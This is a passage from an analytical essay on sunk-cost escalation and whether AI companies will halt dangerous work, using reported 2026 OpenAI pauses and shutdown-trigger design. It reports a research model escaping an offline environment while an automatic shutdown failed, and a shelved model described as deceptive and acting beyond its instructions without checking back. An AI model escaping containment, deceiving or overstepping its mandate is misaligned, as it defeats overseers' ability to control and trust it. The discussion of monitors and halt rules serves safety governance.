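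Stopping customer services as well would have been far more expensive. 刘 reports that OpenAI's revenue was $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $1 billion every two weeks. A full halt of the same length would have put most of that at risk, along with future business from any customers who left. It would have saved some running costs, but the partial pause let OpenAI keep almost all of its income.

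### The pause in September

On September 20 an internal research model gained limited access to the internet from an environment that was supposed to keep it offline. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026). The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

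Under procedures OpenAI had published in August, staff had 30 minutes after the most serious kind of alert to check whether it was a false alarm, and were expected to pause the activity unless it was. The broken shutdown is a simpler explanation for part of the delay than reluctance to interrupt an expensive run, because staff may have assumed that the run had already stopped.

On September 25 OpenAI announced that it had paused training and evaluation of its most capable models and had stopped running them with tools such as web search. ChatGPT and the service through which other companies use its models continued as normal, according to the Chinese newspaper 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that training resumed on October 1.

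This pause could have lasted anywhere from six to eleven days. Training resumed eleven days after the escape and six days after the announcement, but OpenAI may have stopped some of the work before it told the public.

Reports also differ on the reason for the pause. Condon writes that it came hours after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on US government websites during the summer. The timing is right, but OpenAI's incident report, as described by TechSpot, links the pause to the escape on September 20. Reuters gave the same cause in October. The agents' behaviour on government websites was a separate matter that became public on the same day.

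OpenAI used the pause to look for further weaknesses. It set teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found before it resumed training. It told the public on October 23, three weeks after training had resumed, so outsiders could not question whether the new safeguards were good enough before OpenAI relied on them. That same week, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal system earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had fixed the ones that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

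OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model that had escaped. It planned to start again with extra work on alignment, meaning training that makes a model behave as its developers intend. A company reluctant to waste past spending would have been tempted to repair the model and carry on. But OpenAI has not said how much the abandoned run cost, and it may have been a small research project. If so, this is a weaker example of ignoring sunk costs than abandoning a model close to release would be.

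### The model that OpenAI shelved

On September 28, three days after announcing the September pause, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model had shown high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

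This is the hardest of the three decisions to reconcile with a strong sunk-cost effect. OpenAI must already have paid for most of the model's development, and only a few weeks remained before its release. In Garland and Conlon's experiments, people were especially keen to continue when a project was nearly complete.

OpenAI had other products to sell, though. It had launched GPT-6 Astra at the start of the month and two more GPT-6 models, Sol and Luna, the week before it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). Customers who would have bought the new model could keep paying for the existing ones, so OpenAI gave up only the extra income a better model would have brought in, less whatever a deceptive one might have cost it in complaints and lawsuits. OpenAI could also reuse some of the data, software and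 experience from GPT-6.1 Astra in a successor, so shelving the model did not waste everything it had spent.

A start-up with only one model would face a much harder decision, because refusing to release it would leave the company with no income. A smaller developer might therefore not do what OpenAI did.

### Investors and the dispute over slowing down

When OpenAI paused its training, its revenue had grown by 18% between the first and second quarters, but its operating loss had widened from $9.3 billion to $12.3 billion. 刘 reports that some shareholders were disappointed, particularly because Anthropic was growing faster. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's investors wanted its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to tone down his warnings about AI, while another thought the warnings were credible. Investors in both companies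 had put in large sums, but their complaints about slow growth and Amodei's warnings concern the future value of their shares.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said in August that its safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Anthropic had once promised to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control, but it weakened that promise in February 2026. The reasoning Axios quotes concerns what happens when one developer pauses alone. By late September, however, 北京商报 was reporting that Anthropic had paused non-essential training and moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability work after incidents of its own. This was also a partial measure, and milder than OpenAI's, since Anthropic presumably regarded its most valuable training as essential.

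The heads of both companies nevertheless wanted the industry to slow down. When OpenAI announced its first pause, Altman wrote that the whole field would have to agree on safety standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime." In September he talked with his staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). He then publicly supported Amodei's call for slower development. TechSpot reports that this helped trigger an antitrust lawsuit. Competitors that agree to hold back their products may break competition law, which gives each company a reason to prefer limited measures it can take alone.

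These calls seem to count against the claim that heavy investment makes leaders cling to their plans, since two companies with enormous commitments to AI were asking to develop it more slowly. But a slowdown that applied to everyone would also protect what the companies had built. Neither would lose ground to the other, and their existing models would earn money for longer before better ones replaced them. Axios points out that the leading companies had settled on the gentle word "pacing", and that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping.

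President Trump opposed even a slowdown. After meeting the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, and agreeing to share information about the dangers of AI, he told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was well ahead of China and intended to stay there. Condon reports that Trump also thought fears about AI were overblown. Neither reason depends on past investment, since both would apply even if the United States had spent nothing to gain its lead.

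Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, said that AI companies that could not control their systems should shut down, according to TechSpot. This would be much harsher on those companies than any pause OpenAI announced, but it would place no limits on the others, which could go on buying Nvidia's chips. Nvidia's interest here is in future sales, regardless of how much its customers have already spent.

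### Two readings of the pauses

The pauses rule out the crudest version of the claim about AI, that companies with so much invested cannot stop anything. The Verge's *OpenAI hit the brakes. Now what?* lists OpenAI's reasons to move fast, including its plan to go public and intense competition, and notes that the company slowed down anyway. It calls the decision a public test of the idea, promoted by safety advocates for years, that companies should be willing to drop out of the race. OpenAI went on to pause a second time, discard a training run and shelve a new model within about six weeks.

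Someone who accepts the fourth premise could reply that it would lead us to expect these measures, because each was partial. OpenAI decided what to stop, judged for itself when the work was safe to resume, and kept its customer services running throughout.

OpenAI's choice of what to protect is a better clue to its motives. The training runs and the shelved model had cost money but were not yet earning any, while the services it left alone brought in about $1 billion every two weeks. If the company had mainly wanted to avoid wasting past spending, it should have been at least as reluctant to discard a training run or an almost finished model as to interrupt ChatGPT. Its choices fit better with a wish to protect future income. Postponing the largest planned run is consistent with both motives, because the run had not started, so delaying it wasted little past spending and gave up no current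 income.

Safety could also explain why OpenAI paused internal research and testing but kept its products on sale. The July and September escapes both happened during internal work, and the products had been through tests that the research models had not. A company that cared only about preventing harm might have paused the same things, although it might also have checked whether the models its customers were using had the same faults.

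It is also unclear whether any of these incidents called for a full halt, and the premise concerns emergencies that do. If OpenAI needed only to secure its research systems, a partial pause was the right response. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* proposes requiring an operator to halt a model that has run beyond its safeguards and caused losses. This rule would probably cover the two models involved in the July attack, but it would not automatically extend to everything else the company ran.

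The second response should be more revealing than the first. In September, after the August overhaul, a research model still got onto the internet. OpenAI then paused evaluations and tool use as well as training. This pause was broader than the earlier two-week pause in reinforcement learning, but shorter. OpenAI considered the escape less serious than the attack on Hugging Face, so a shorter pause may have been proportionate. It does not seem to have been repeating a measure that had failed. But OpenAI said that it expected to pause again as AI developed, and a long series of pauses could be either sensible maintenance or a way of indefinitely putting off the decision to halt.

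Some observers doubted that safety was the real reason for the August pause. 刘 quotes internet users who thought it might be marketing, or who worried that companies would learn to blame safety when a training run was going badly. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether a run was stopped because it was dangerous or because it was failing. If it was already failing, stopping it would show that OpenAI could cut its losses, but would be little evidence of how it would treat a successful model that was dangerous. Siddiqui reported that by September OpenAI was so short of computing capacity that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing training may therefore have cost the company less than usual, if it could use the same chips to serve customers.

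Commentators on the pauses have mostly argued about commercial pressure. The Verge treats OpenAI's decision as evidence that a company can slow down despite its rivals. 刘 ends by asking whether a leading developer would delay training and releases for a risk that nobody has fully measured, while competitors speed up and investors demand growth. Both arguments are close to the claim about AI, but they concern what a company could lose in future rather than what it has already invested.

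Comparing OpenAI with Anthropic does not separate the effect of past investment from that of forgone revenue either. Anthropic earned more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter, so it had more income to protect, and it seems to have paused less, which fits the forgone-revenue explanation. But Anthropic also claimed to have better safeguards, and the two companies had different incidents, investors and amounts of past spending. Almost any explanation would fit just two companies with so many differences.

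OpenAI's internal records would provide a better test. During the summer, the company reviewed its paused research one workload at a time to decide what could resume. Some workloads must have cost much more than others by then. If those that had cost more restarted sooner than others with similar risks, prospects and remaining work, that would be evidence of a sunk-cost effect. The comparison would also have to allow for the priority OpenAI gave to safety research when it moved work to more secure systems.

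## Methods that reduce escalation, and their use in AI emergencies

Bias and financial interest need different remedies, and most of the methods researchers have tested address only bias. These methods change what people think about before deciding, when they commit themselves, or who makes the decision. Participants in these studies could usually consider a business case calmly, so the results may not carry over to a few frantic hours at an AI company.

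### Minimum targets and accountability

In 1992 Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw compared six ways of persuading people to invest less in a failing course of action. Pala, Vriens and Vennix summarise the results in *Effects of causal loop diagrams on escalating commitment*:

| Technique | What it involved | Did people invest less? |
|---|---|---|
| Thorough analysis | Listing the advantages and disadvantages of each option | No |
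| Minimum targets | Naming results below which the policy would change | Yes |
| Reduced threat | Easing people's worries about justifying themselves | Yes |
| Decisions as a sign of ability | Telling people that their choices revealed how able they were | No |
| Accountability for the process | Telling people that others would judge how they decided | Yes |
| Accountability for the outcome | Telling people that others would judge how their first investment turned out | No, they invested more |

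This pattern fits self-justification. An employee has a reason to defend a bad investment if her employer judges her by results. If her employer judges her methods instead, she can admit that the investment failed and still get credit for deciding carefully.

The accountability results, however, have not been replicated. FORRT's *Deescalation strategies*, an entry in an online atlas of repeated studies, lists one attempt to replicate the 1992 work. In that 2021 study, Schulz-Hardt and colleagues kept as close as possible to the original materials and did not find the original effects. A second experiment with a stronger form of accountability did not find them either. A board should therefore not rely on telling an executive that it will judge her by her methods. The replication did not cover minimum targets.

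Reducing the threat may also work less well outside the laboratory. Dunegan and colleagues tested advice about escalation in a working organisation and found no evidence that lowering the risk attached to failure makes people escalate less.

Self-affirmation, in which people reflect on something they value about themselves, is another way to reduce the need for self-justification. In 2008 Niro Sivanathan and colleagues found that it made people escalate less if the quality they reflected on was unrelated to the failing decision, but more if it was their skill as decision-makers. A board that began a crisis meeting by praising a founder's judgement might therefore make her less willing to stop.

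Pala and colleagues tried to help people understand why a strategy might be failing. Students imagined they were directors of a supermarket chain, wrote a paragraph in favour of a discount strategy, and then learned that it was doing badly. They could invest up to €1 million more in it. Those who received no help invested an average of €624,000, compared with €489,000 for those given a list of factors affecting the business and €433,000 for those given a diagram of how the factors influenced each other. Only the difference between the diagram and no help was clearly larger than chance would produce. The analysis covers 116 of the 168 participants. The case had no correct answer, so some of those who invested less may have been too cautious.

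### Stopping rules and new decision-makers

*Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain* (Boulding, Morgan and Staelin, 1997) studied senior executives, who are closer to the people who would decide on an AI halt. The executives had to choose whether to keep selling a failing new product. *Stuck in the Past* (Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin, 2006) reports that between 45% and 100% of them kept it, depending on the version of the case. All 20 academic experts who received the financial information chose to stop.

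Boulding and colleagues tested five remedies. Giving executives better information, such as a reminder of what else they could do with the money, did not help much. Asking them at the launch to write their own rule for when to stop did not help much either, and some ignored the rule they had written. A rule that the company had fixed in advance worked better, and handing the decision to someone new worked slightly better still, but neither remedy removed the bias completely.

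The failure of self-written rules is hard to reconcile with Simonson and Staw's success with minimum targets, which participants also set for themselves. Perhaps executives are more confident about making exceptions to their own rules. Either way, a promise that an AI company writes for itself and can change at any time seems a weak safeguard.

Biyalogorsky and colleagues looked more closely at why a new decision-maker helps. They asked MBA students and middle managers to consider a company that had launched a truck valve after spending $2.5 million on machinery. Two years later, a production problem that nobody could fix had kept sales low. The participants had the figures to work out that the company could expect to make more by selling the equipment than by continuing, but 68 of 130 (52%) kept the valve on sale.

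Some participants had made the decision to launch the valve and expected a promotion if it succeeded. The others had only given their boss an anonymous forecast, then worked on something else for two years. In both groups, people who had started with a high opinion of the valve judged the bad results more favorably. Participants also gave more weight to whichever figures had turned out better than they expected. For example, market growth had beaten its forecast, but the company's analyst considered market share almost nine times as important.

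Biyalogorsky and colleagues conclude that these earlier beliefs, not responsibility for the launch, drove the escalation. Their experiment shows that beliefs matter, but it was too small to rule out an effect of responsibility. The odds of continuing were about 2.3 times as high for people who had made the launch decision as for the others. After accounting for beliefs about the valve, the researchers found that the odds were still 2.2 times as high, though this difference could now have been due to chance.

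One recommendation is to give the decision to someone with no earlier opinion of the project, which is a stricter condition than not having approved it. Few people at an AI company could meet it. A safety director who had spent two years arguing that a model was sound would not, even if she had no say over spending. An outside expert might, but would need time to learn about the system, and there may not be enough time in an emergency. The company would have to choose the expert in advance and keep her informed without involving her in the project.

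Evidence from outside the laboratory also supports bringing in new decision-makers. Staw and colleagues found that banks recognised more bad loans after senior managers left, and Croco's work on war suggests that leaders whom the public does not blame for a war have less reason to keep fighting. But a newcomer can stop too readily, because an early loss will count against her predecessor.

### When a result only just misses the limit

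Combining a fixed rule with a new decision-maker ought to work better than either alone. Liang (2021), in *The goal is attainable*, found a case in which it made things worse. He adapted the truck valve story for MBA students and told some of them that the valve had to reach a 25% share of the market. After two years it had 23.75%. In a second experiment the minimum was 10%, the share was 9.5%, and students with the rule read that the company should end the project if it missed the target. These are the percentages who continued:

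| | With a rule | Without a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to launch, 23.75% share | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| New to the project, 23.75% share | 68.8% | 35.5% |
| Chose to launch, 9.5% share | 65% | 60% |
| New to the project, 9.5% share | 56% | 25% |

The rule made little difference to students who had launched the valve, but it roughly doubled the share of newcomers who kept the valve. Students with a rule thought the results were less bad and the target easier to reach. Liang's explanation is that the limit becomes a goal in its own right, and people try harder when a goal is close. Students may also have inferred from the rule what the company would accept. If 25% is acceptable, 23.75% sounds almost good enough, but students without the rule could compare the results only with the original, more ambitious forecast.

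Suppose an AI company promises to halt if a model succeeds in 20% of attempts to break out of a test environment, and the model succeeds in 21%. An outside expert who would have found 21% alarming without the rule might instead see a model one percentage point from acceptable, and propose a small fix. Stating clearly that the company must stop may not prevent this, since more than half of the newcomers in Liang's second experiment broke such a rule. Having the system stop automatically when it crosses the limit would be safer, because nobody would have to decide whether a near miss counts.

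### A lender that watched risky loans more closely

A rule that depends on someone's rating of risk can also distort the rating. *Banking on commitment* (McNamara, Moon and Bromiley, 2002) studied commercial lending at an organisation that tried to prevent escalation by monitoring lending officers more closely and moving loans to new decision-makers. Both measures reduced escalation. But the officers knew that classing a borrower as riskier would trigger these measures, and some resisted doing so, then escalated their commitment to the same borrowers. McNamara and colleagues call this intervention avoidance.

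Such avoidance could mislead the lender. Suppose 100 borrowers deserve a "risky" rating. Before the reform, officers rate all 100 correctly but wrongly lend more money to 50 of them. After the reform, they rate only 60 as risky and make bad loans to 12 of those. They keep the other 40 in a safer class and make bad loans to 30 of them. The rate of bad lending falls from 50% to 20% among borrowers rated risky, but only to 42% among all 100. Managers who checked only the risky class would greatly overestimate the reform's success and would no longer know that the other 40 borrowers were risky.

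If a company must halt when its own staff rate a model's hacking ability as "critical", the staff have a reason to rate it as "high" instead. They could avoid a "critical" rating without lying, by asking for one more test or deciding that a flaw in the experiment explained the alarming result. A poorly designed trigger could therefore leave leaders knowing less about the danger than they would with no trigger. But people do sometimes declare that they may have reached a limit, as OpenAI's slowdown on Astra showed.

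Rotating staff can make their ratings more honest. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008) examined a commercial bank's internal reports and found that loan officers held back bad news if it reflected poorly on their own ability. When officers expected a colleague to take over a borrower, their reports became more accurate and contained more bad news. Officers who reported a problem themselves hurt their careers less than those whose successors exposed it, and successors could report bad news in their first six months without harming their own prospects. An AI company could move its safety evaluators from one model to another on a fixed schedule. Much of the benefit would come before anyone moved, because evaluators would know that someone else would soon check their work.

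Rotation does less to fix the incentives that pay creates. J-PAL, a research centre that studies anti-poverty programmes, reports that loan officers who received a bonus for every loan they made inflated their ratings of loan quality. They were also 8 percentage points more likely to approve a given loan than officers whose modest rewards depended on how loans performed. Whole institutions can have a similar incentive. *Evergreening* (Faria-e-Castro, Paul and Sanchéz, 2021) found that US banks with little capital distorted their assessments of borrowers' risk to make their own finances look better, and lent relatively more to the firms whose risk they had understated. An AI company that depended on a single model would have a strong reason to rate it as safe, so outsiders should check that company's ratings especially carefully.

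### Shutdown triggers for AI

These studies suggest basing a trigger on an event that anyone can verify, such as a model reaching the internet from an environment that was supposed to keep it offline. Staff can argue about what such an event means, but they will find it much harder to deny that it happened. But the event may come too late. If a model could copy itself to other computers as soon as it got online, the trigger would have to depend on an earlier sign of danger, usually a test whose results someone has to interpret.

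The rule should then specify how many tests to run. Suppose a test detects a dangerous model 80% of the time and wrongly fails a safe one 5% of the time, and that the results are independent.

| Rule | Chance of missing a dangerous model | Chance of halting a safe model |
|---|---|---|
| One test | 20% | 5% |
| Up to three tests, and one pass is enough | 49% | 0.01% |
| Three tests, and one failure triggers a halt | 0.8% | 14% |

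A company that allows itself two retests more than doubles its chance of missing a dangerous model, though each retest may seem reasonable to the people who ask for it. The strictest rule catches nearly every dangerous model but also halts one safe model in seven. That may be acceptable if a halt lasts a week, but much less so if it ends the project. In Heath's work on mental budgets, people who had set a firm limit similarly gave up on projects that were still worth finishing. A company could therefore use sensitive triggers for short pauses and demand stronger evidence before abandoning a model.

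An automatic pause prevents further damage while people decide what to do, but it also makes restarting the system the active choice. In Feldman and Wong's experiments, people were more willing to continue a failing project when continuing required action, so leaders who feel they must do something after an incident might be too eager to restart. Giving the decision to someone outside the project and setting restart conditions in advance would reduce that risk.

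The company should also rehearse the shutdown, to make it a familiar response under stress and to catch problems like the failure of OpenAI's automatic shutdown in September 2026.

### Protecting those who would lose money

A company that expects to lose billions by halting will look for ways around even a well-designed trigger. In the earlier example of a model whose damage could spread, continuing was worth $4 billion more to the company than pausing, because it would pay for only a tenth of the damage. If the company were liable for enough of the damage, and could pay, it would prefer to pause.

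Compensation of more than $4 billion for pausing would also be enough. Whether companies would pause unnecessarily to collect the money depends on the amount. A company certain that its model was safe would earn $44 billion by continuing and $35 billion by pausing, so an extra $5 billion would not tempt it to pause. It would, however, tempt any company that put the chance of danger above 16%.

Compensation for a safety halt need not come from taxpayers. Landlords and electricity suppliers could agree to suspend a company's payments during the halt in return for higher prices at other times. But compensation works better alongside liability than in place of it, because on its own it weakens the company's reason to build safe systems.

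Engineers whose shares will lose value if a release slips also have a financial interest in going ahead, much like loan officers who earn a bonus for every loan. A company could pay a fixed salary to the staff who rate a model's danger, and guarantee that nobody will lose their job for triggering a pause that proves unnecessary. Dunegan and colleagues' result suggests that the guarantee alone might not reduce escalation.

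### Proposals in late 2026

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), in the AI policy publication Transformer, describes three major proposals by members of Congress to regulate the most advanced AI, none of which had become law by December 4. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, and let the government block dangerous models. The regulator deciding on a model would not have invested in it and would earn nothing from it. But Biyalogorsky and colleagues' results suggest that officials who strongly believe in AI's benefits could still be slow to accept bad news.

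Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would provide someone to make the decision to halt AI, but it would set no binding federal safety standards on which to base that decision. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company released an advanced model, so the company could no longer release one simply by playing down a warning. But approval at release would come too late for accidents during internal work, such as both of OpenAI's escapes in 2026.

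The SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft, would do the most to address financial interest. It would make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see test results that managers might prefer to withhold. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it immediately, they would not apply before mid-2028.

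On November 30, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman suggested that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Shared limits would reduce a company's fear of falling behind rivals, which liability and compensation do not address directly. Companies would also decide in advance when to stop and check their safeguards.

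The suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. Companies would calculate it rather than judge it, so they could not bias the result as easily as a lending officer can bias a rating. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Anthropic's Jared Kaplan argues that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, is easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. A company could then stay within the limit while its models became more dangerous in ways perplexity did not capture, much as the lender's worst borrowers could stay out of the risky class.

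| Measure | Effect on biased judgement | Effect on financial interest |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger fixed in advance | Reduces it if staff cannot reinterpret the result | None, so the company may look for ways around it |
| Decision-maker with no earlier opinion | Reduces it | Avoids it only if that person is independent of the company |
| Compensation or suspended payments | None | Makes halting less costly |
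| FRONTIER and MONITOR bills | Bring in outside judgement | Let the government overrule the company |
| SAFE AI bill | Brings in outside judgement | Also makes harm more costly to the developer |
| Limits shared by AI companies | Fix the stopping points in advance | Reduce losses to rivals |

### AI systems as advisers

An AI adviser may seem an ideal independent judge because it has no career to protect and did not approve the investment. *Getting out of the Big-Muddy* (Barkett, Long and Kröger, 2025) tested this idea by giving versions of Staw's investment task to o4-mini, an OpenAI model far less capable than those of late 2026.

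When the model decided alone, it showed no sign of escalation. After bad results, it gave the original division an average of $4.65 million of the $20 million if it had chosen that division itself, and $5.18 million if it had inherited the choice. The people in Dhanda and colleagues' experiment gave $8.41 million and $6.99 million in the same two cases. After good results, the model gave the original division more than $14 million in both cases. It seems to have favoured whichever division had done better recently, which avoids escalation but does not always lead to the better investment.

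Barkett and colleagues then had the model advise a vice president who had made the first investment. The model supported him in none of 500 trials when he wanted to put more money into a failing division, and in only 12.6% of trials when he wanted to move the money to the other division. These figures are hard to interpret because the study does not make clear whether "support" means agreeing with the vice president or favouring the original division. If the model did oppose both plans, a leader in an emergency would learn little from its advice.

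In a third experiment, two copies of the model exchanged three rounds of messages about a failing division that had already received money. They escalated in 46.2% of trials when one copy was in charge and the other only advised, and in 99.2% when they were equals. However, the published numbers are inconsistent. The average shares of money reported for the two arrangements, 46% and 99%, cannot produce the overall average of 49% in the same table. Other researchers should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on it. If the result holds, it would be a serious warning against asking a committee of AI agents whether to halt.

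In the last experiment, the model played an executive under heavy pressure who had championed a declining division for over two decades. His stock options depended on the division, his job was at risk, he was getting divorced, and he had a child's college fees to pay. The model gave the division an average of 69% of a $50 million budget, and at least 60% in 97.45% of 2,000 trials. Barkett and colleagues did not run a version without the pressures, so we can't tell how much difference they made. Because the executive would profit personally if the division recovered, the model may also have been accurately playing a man with a financial interest rather than making an error about sunk costs.

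A company that tells an AI adviser to act as a loyal member of the leadership team may get advice that defends the leadership's investment. The same model could answer very differently if asked to assess the danger to the public.

Newer work suggests that warning a model about bias is not enough. *CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested three models for several biases of judgement, including the sunk-cost effect, using questions published by Malberg and colleagues (2024). Each question came in two versions, one of which included something that might trigger the bias. The trigger shifted the models' answers by an average of 3 to 8 points on a 100-point scale. Instructions meant to prevent these biases slightly reduced accuracy. Adjusting the models' internal activity as they answered worked better, reducing biased responses by 26–32% across all the kinds of bias tested, but in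 one model the adjustment for judgement biases considerably reduced other abilities. The paper gives no separate result for sunk costs, and all three models were old by 2026.

A company can test an AI adviser for sunk-cost bias in a way that would be very difficult with a human. It can give the same model two descriptions of an emergency that differ only in how much the company has already spent, and repeat the comparison hundreds of times. If the advice changes with the spending, the adviser is unreliable on this point. If it does not change, the leaders have at least one opinion that their past investment has not influenced. They should get this advice from a system other than the one they may need to halt, preferably one built by a different company, because a model from the same family could share its fault. They might still ignore the advice, as some executives in Boulding and colleagues'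 study ignored rules they had written themselves.
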